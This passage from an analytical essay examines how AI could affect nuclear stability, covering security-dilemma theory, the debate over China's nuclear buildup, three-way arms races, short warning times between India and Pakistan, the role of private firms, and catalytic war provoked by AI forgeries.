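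The political scientist Randall Schweller argues that there is no security dilemma when one side is greedy, which is close to Tang's position. Glaser's mixed category, states that are both greedy and fearful, is more useful for assessing the risk of a nuclear first strike, because a greedy government can still fear losing its missiles, and that fear gives it a second reason to attack.

### How a state could find out

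The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled how two players might learn each other's motives over two rounds with different stakes. A benign player scores 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. If it thinks the other is benign with probability t, and expects only benign players to cooperate, then cooperating is worth 2t − (1 − t) and refusing is worth t, so cooperating is better when t is above one half. A hostile player would rather exploit than cooperate, so it always refuses in the last round.

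Kydd found that some first-round stakes are low enough for a benign player to risk cooperating but high enough that a hostile player would rather exploit the other immediately. A player that cooperates at those stakes therefore shows that it is benign. In theory, this works no matter how little the players trust each other at the start.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players accounted for less than 60 per cent of cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence that a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, their share rose to nearly 85 per cent, but many benign players would not risk cooperating. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often when the stakes were between these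 two levels.

Initial distrust did far more damage than the model predicts. When players began with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are poor stand-ins for heads of government, but they had an advantage over governments because they knew the rules, the payoffs and the odds.

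To signal peaceful motives in naval AI, a state might withdraw drones from one submarine base for a season. This would be an intermediate step between a pledge, which is too easy for a hostile state to make, and publishing submarine patrol routes, which could deprive a peaceful state of its deterrent. Even a successful signal reveals only current motives. Glaser notes that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to today's goals, so a state may reasonably fear that a peaceful rival will become greedy later.

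### The dispute over China's aims

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, has published several arguments that China is revisionist, meaning it wants to overturn the existing order. Dodge and Hochberg say American and Chinese goals for that order fundamentally conflict, and cite Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan. Most of their evidence is about China's political aims and its conduct in trade and technology.

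Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, concludes partly from China's nuclear buildup that the country wants to coerce its neighbours and keep the United States out of a regional war. Xi wants to achieve "national rejuvenation" by 2049, including unification with Taiwan, and refuses to rule out force. The Pentagon estimates that China passed 600 warheads in 2024 and will have 1,000 by 2030. New silos and solid-fuelled missiles would let China fire faster, and the DF-26 could hit American bases in the region precisely. Ellis also points out that China is building more weapons than it thought necessary when the American and Russian arsenals were much larger.

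Her historical comparison has a weakness, because what a rival's warheads can destroy matters more than their number. American submarine warheads have become far better at destroying hardened silos since the 1980s, so a small Chinese force might have been safer from the larger but less accurate American arsenal of that time than from today's.

Other researchers give more weight to fear. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023) studied Chinese-language writings on nuclear strategy and found growing concern that the United States might use nuclear weapons in a limited way. They attribute this concern to the shifting conventional balance and to new low-yield American weapons. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, thinks China wants to secure its second strike and avoid coercion rather than seek numerical superiority. American intelligence agencies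 also wrote in their 2024 threat assessment, quoted by Just Security, that Beijing worried an American first strike had become more likely.

Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, argues that neither explanation is enough. He gives four reasons to doubt that American weapons are the main cause of the build-up:

1. American improvements have been gradual, and China did not expand its arsenal much after Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983 or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.
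2. Silos are an expensive way to overcome missile defences, compared with better decoys or missiles that manoeuvre.
3. Senior Chinese experts were saying shortly before the discovery of the silos that the existing deterrent was still credible.
4. Beijing first said nothing and then denied a major expansion, although blaming American weapons would have put pressure on Washington.

The third reason is the most persuasive, because these experts had followed American technology closely and saw no need for a rapid build-up. The second is evidence against fear of missile defence as a motive, but not against fear of a disarming strike, since Zhao accepts that many silos could help prevent one. The fourth is weaker, because a government that thinks its missiles are vulnerable has good reason not to say so.

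Zhao thinks China is expanding its nuclear arsenal because Xi sees a larger one as a way to make the United States accept China's political system and coexist with it. He attributes that belief to both insecurity and ambition. Nuclear experts have lost influence as Xi has gathered power, so the build-up may not follow any precise military requirement.

Even the size of China's buildup is uncertain. Zhao's *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion* cites a Pentagon estimate of about 200 warheads in 2019, while Ellis says generous estimates for the two decades to 2020 were 350 to 400. An arsenal of 600 would be three times the Pentagon estimate but only about one and a half times the estimates Ellis gives. In *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered* (2024), Haines, as head of American intelligence, told Congress that the "ultimate intent" behind the growth remained a priority for her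 agencies.

The evidence fits a state driven by both greed and fear better than one driven by either alone. Greed alone would not make a Chinese first strike on the American arsenal attractive, since 1,000 warheads could not destroy submarines that China cannot find. But greed would make a conventional war over Taiwan more likely. American software that tracks Chinese launchers might help deter that war, but if the war began, the software would give Chinese leaders a reason to fire early.

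In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Jackson, a former Pentagon official, writes that the United States could be a revisionist power too. He thinks that neither the United States nor China wants to strike first, but that their technology and nuclear postures have trapped them in a security dilemma anyway.

### A third nuclear rival

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a two-power nuclear order giving way to a "more volatile tripolar one". In 2022 the head of US Strategic Command said his staff were "furiously" rewriting deterrence theory to deal with a "three body problem", according to Arms Control Today.

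Suppose the United States faces two rivals with 300 missile silos each and plans to aim two warheads at every silo, which requires 1,200 warheads. American planners see 600 for each rival, but each rival has to consider that all 1,200 could be aimed at it, or four per silo. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, on average fewer than one of the 300 silos would survive, compared with 12 at two warheads per silo. A force that Washington built to cover both rivals therefore looks to each of them like a much better first-strike force. If both respond by adding silos, Washington needs still more warheads.

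Three-way races are also harder to stop. In the earlier two-state example, each response was half the size of the build-up before it, so the total never passed 200. With three states that all fear one another, the first adds 100 missiles and the other two add 50 each. The first then adds 50 in response to their combined 100, and the other two each add 25 in response to each other's 50. Every round adds another 100 missiles, so the total grows without limit.

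The race does die out if two of the three don't fear each other, for example if Russia and China respond only to the United States, which responds to both. The total then approaches 400, still twice that of a race between two states. CNAS reports growing coordination between Beijing and Moscow, which gives American planners more reason to prepare for both at once. But Zhao (2024) noted in lecture slides that China does not appreciate American concern about facing two near-peer nuclear rivals.

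These races depend on the belief that a state must match its rivals' forces. Deterrence by retaliation requires only enough surviving weapons to punish an attacker, and the same hidden submarines can threaten Russia and China at once. Glaser takes this view in *The US Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*. A government may still want a reserve in case it uses many of its weapons against one rival and then faces the other, but that reserve can be much smaller than a second arsenal.

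AI surveillance can alarm a third country even when nobody builds more weapons. If the United States launched satellites to find Chinese missile launchers, they would also pass over Russia, and the same software could search those images. Russia already has reasons for suspicion. *A Crisis of Diverging Perspectives* (2020) argues that for much of the previous two decades, the United States and Russia had each taken defensive steps that made the other less secure.

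### India and Pakistan

Glaser considers the security dilemma between the American and Chinese homelands mild, because the Pacific makes invasion almost impossible and both countries can field nuclear forces that would survive an attack. India and Pakistan share a land border and a territorial dispute, and their capitals are only about 700 kilometres apart.

A missile would take a little over six minutes to travel 700 kilometres, according to a rough calculation that ignores air resistance, the Earth's curvature and the time the engines burn. On the most efficient path, the flight time over a distance R is √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In Blair's timetable for an attack on the United States, the president's briefing ends nine or ten minutes after launch. If an Indian or Pakistani leader followed the same procedure, the missile would land before the briefing ended.

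| | United States and Russia | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time of a land-based missile | About 30 minutes | About 6 minutes between the capitals |
| Time to deliberate under Blair's procedure | About 7 minutes | None |
| Distance a launcher could drive during the flight | 20 kilometres | 4 kilometres |

Faster warning software could save only a minute or two, which is too little for a considered decision. The practical choices are to disperse weapons early, give commanders authority to launch, or accept an attack and retaliate afterwards. The first two become more dangerous in a crisis because a rival may misread the movement of launchers and a commander may make a mistake.

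Short distances also help an attacker hit moving targets. If a launcher can go in any direction, the area an attacker has to cover is about 25 times smaller after a six-minute missile flight than after a 30-minute one. AI that found launchers reliably would therefore lower the threshold for a first strike more in South Asia than between the United States and Russia. For now, India and Pakistan probably have far less surveillance than the United States, which protects their launchers.

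India also has to consider China. Pakistan may see an Indian force large enough to deter China as a force for disarming Pakistan, so an American build-up aimed at China could eventually affect Pakistan.

### Firms as actors

Johnson's third reason for calling AI the worst aggravator was that private firms outside state control drive much of its development. Governments have traditionally feared each other, and he expects them to increasingly fear firms as well. Companies own AI models, satellites and data that armed forces use, and a rival state has to guess both what a company will do and whether the company's government ordered it.

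Arms Control Today gives the example of Elon Musk, who changed how Starlink, his company's satellite internet network, operated, apparently in response to a nuclear threat from Putin. His caution may have reduced the danger at the time, but Russia may also have learned from it that a nuclear threat can influence a businessman even when it does not influence a government.

Private analysts and companies can expose what governments want to hide. When outside analysts revealed China's new silos, other countries could plan with better information, but governments no longer controlled when the news came out. In a crisis, a company that published new pictures of dispersing launchers could create public pressure for a response before officials understood what the movement meant.

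AI firms have also acquired capabilities of military value. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws, some in every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that one firm can now produce greater offensive cyber capability than states can. Outsiders can't check that comparison, because intelligence agencies keep the flaws they find secret. A rival might still assume that Washington could use any flaws an American firm finds, including any in military networks.

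A foreign state may use the firm's products too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. About four of the intrusions succeeded. A victim might trace such an attack to an American company's model and wrongly blame the American government.

Private ownership mainly affects the fear of attack and the chance of error. It does not change the first-strike threshold unless a firm's technology makes nuclear forces easier to find or destroy. Governments can also regulate firms in their own territory, so firms that are "outside state control" in some countries today need not remain so.

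### Catalytic war

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. No such war has occurred, but during the Cold War the main worry was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set one off between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Johnson argues in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that AI makes it more plausible that a third party could provoke a war between two nuclear powers, because forging evidence is much easier than acquiring a nuclear weapon. He imagines three ways this might happen. A group could attack the networks of two rivals and make each believe the other did it. Someone could flood social media with fake satellite images of one side's nuclear launchers on the move. Hackers could make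 a deepfake video of one side's generals planning a first strike and plant it where the other side's intelligence software would collect it.

A crude version of this happened in 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry said the report was fictitious. The incident shows that a senior official can react publicly to a story before checking it, though a tweet is a far less serious step than a launch order.

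To cause a nuclear war, a forgery would have to reach a leader, survive checks by intelligence officers, and raise the leader's estimate of p above c/d before the other government can explain. Each step is unlikely, but AI lets people try many times. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war, 1,000 independent attempts would together have almost a 10 per cent chance of starting one. Real attempts would not be independent, since officials who had seen hundreds of fakes would become harder to fool. They might also start to dismiss genuine warnings.

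Johnson considers the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan a good example of the conditions a provocateur could exploit. It combined cross-border terrorist attacks, disputed territory, growing arsenals and nuclear threats on social media. He does not claim that anyone tried to exploit it. He accepts that software might expose a forgery in time, or that one government might reassure the other through private channels.

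Unlike a missile warning, a forged video does not by itself create a deadline for responding. A leader can take an hour to compare it with other intelligence and call the rival, provided enough of the country's weapons would survive an attack if the video turned out to be real.
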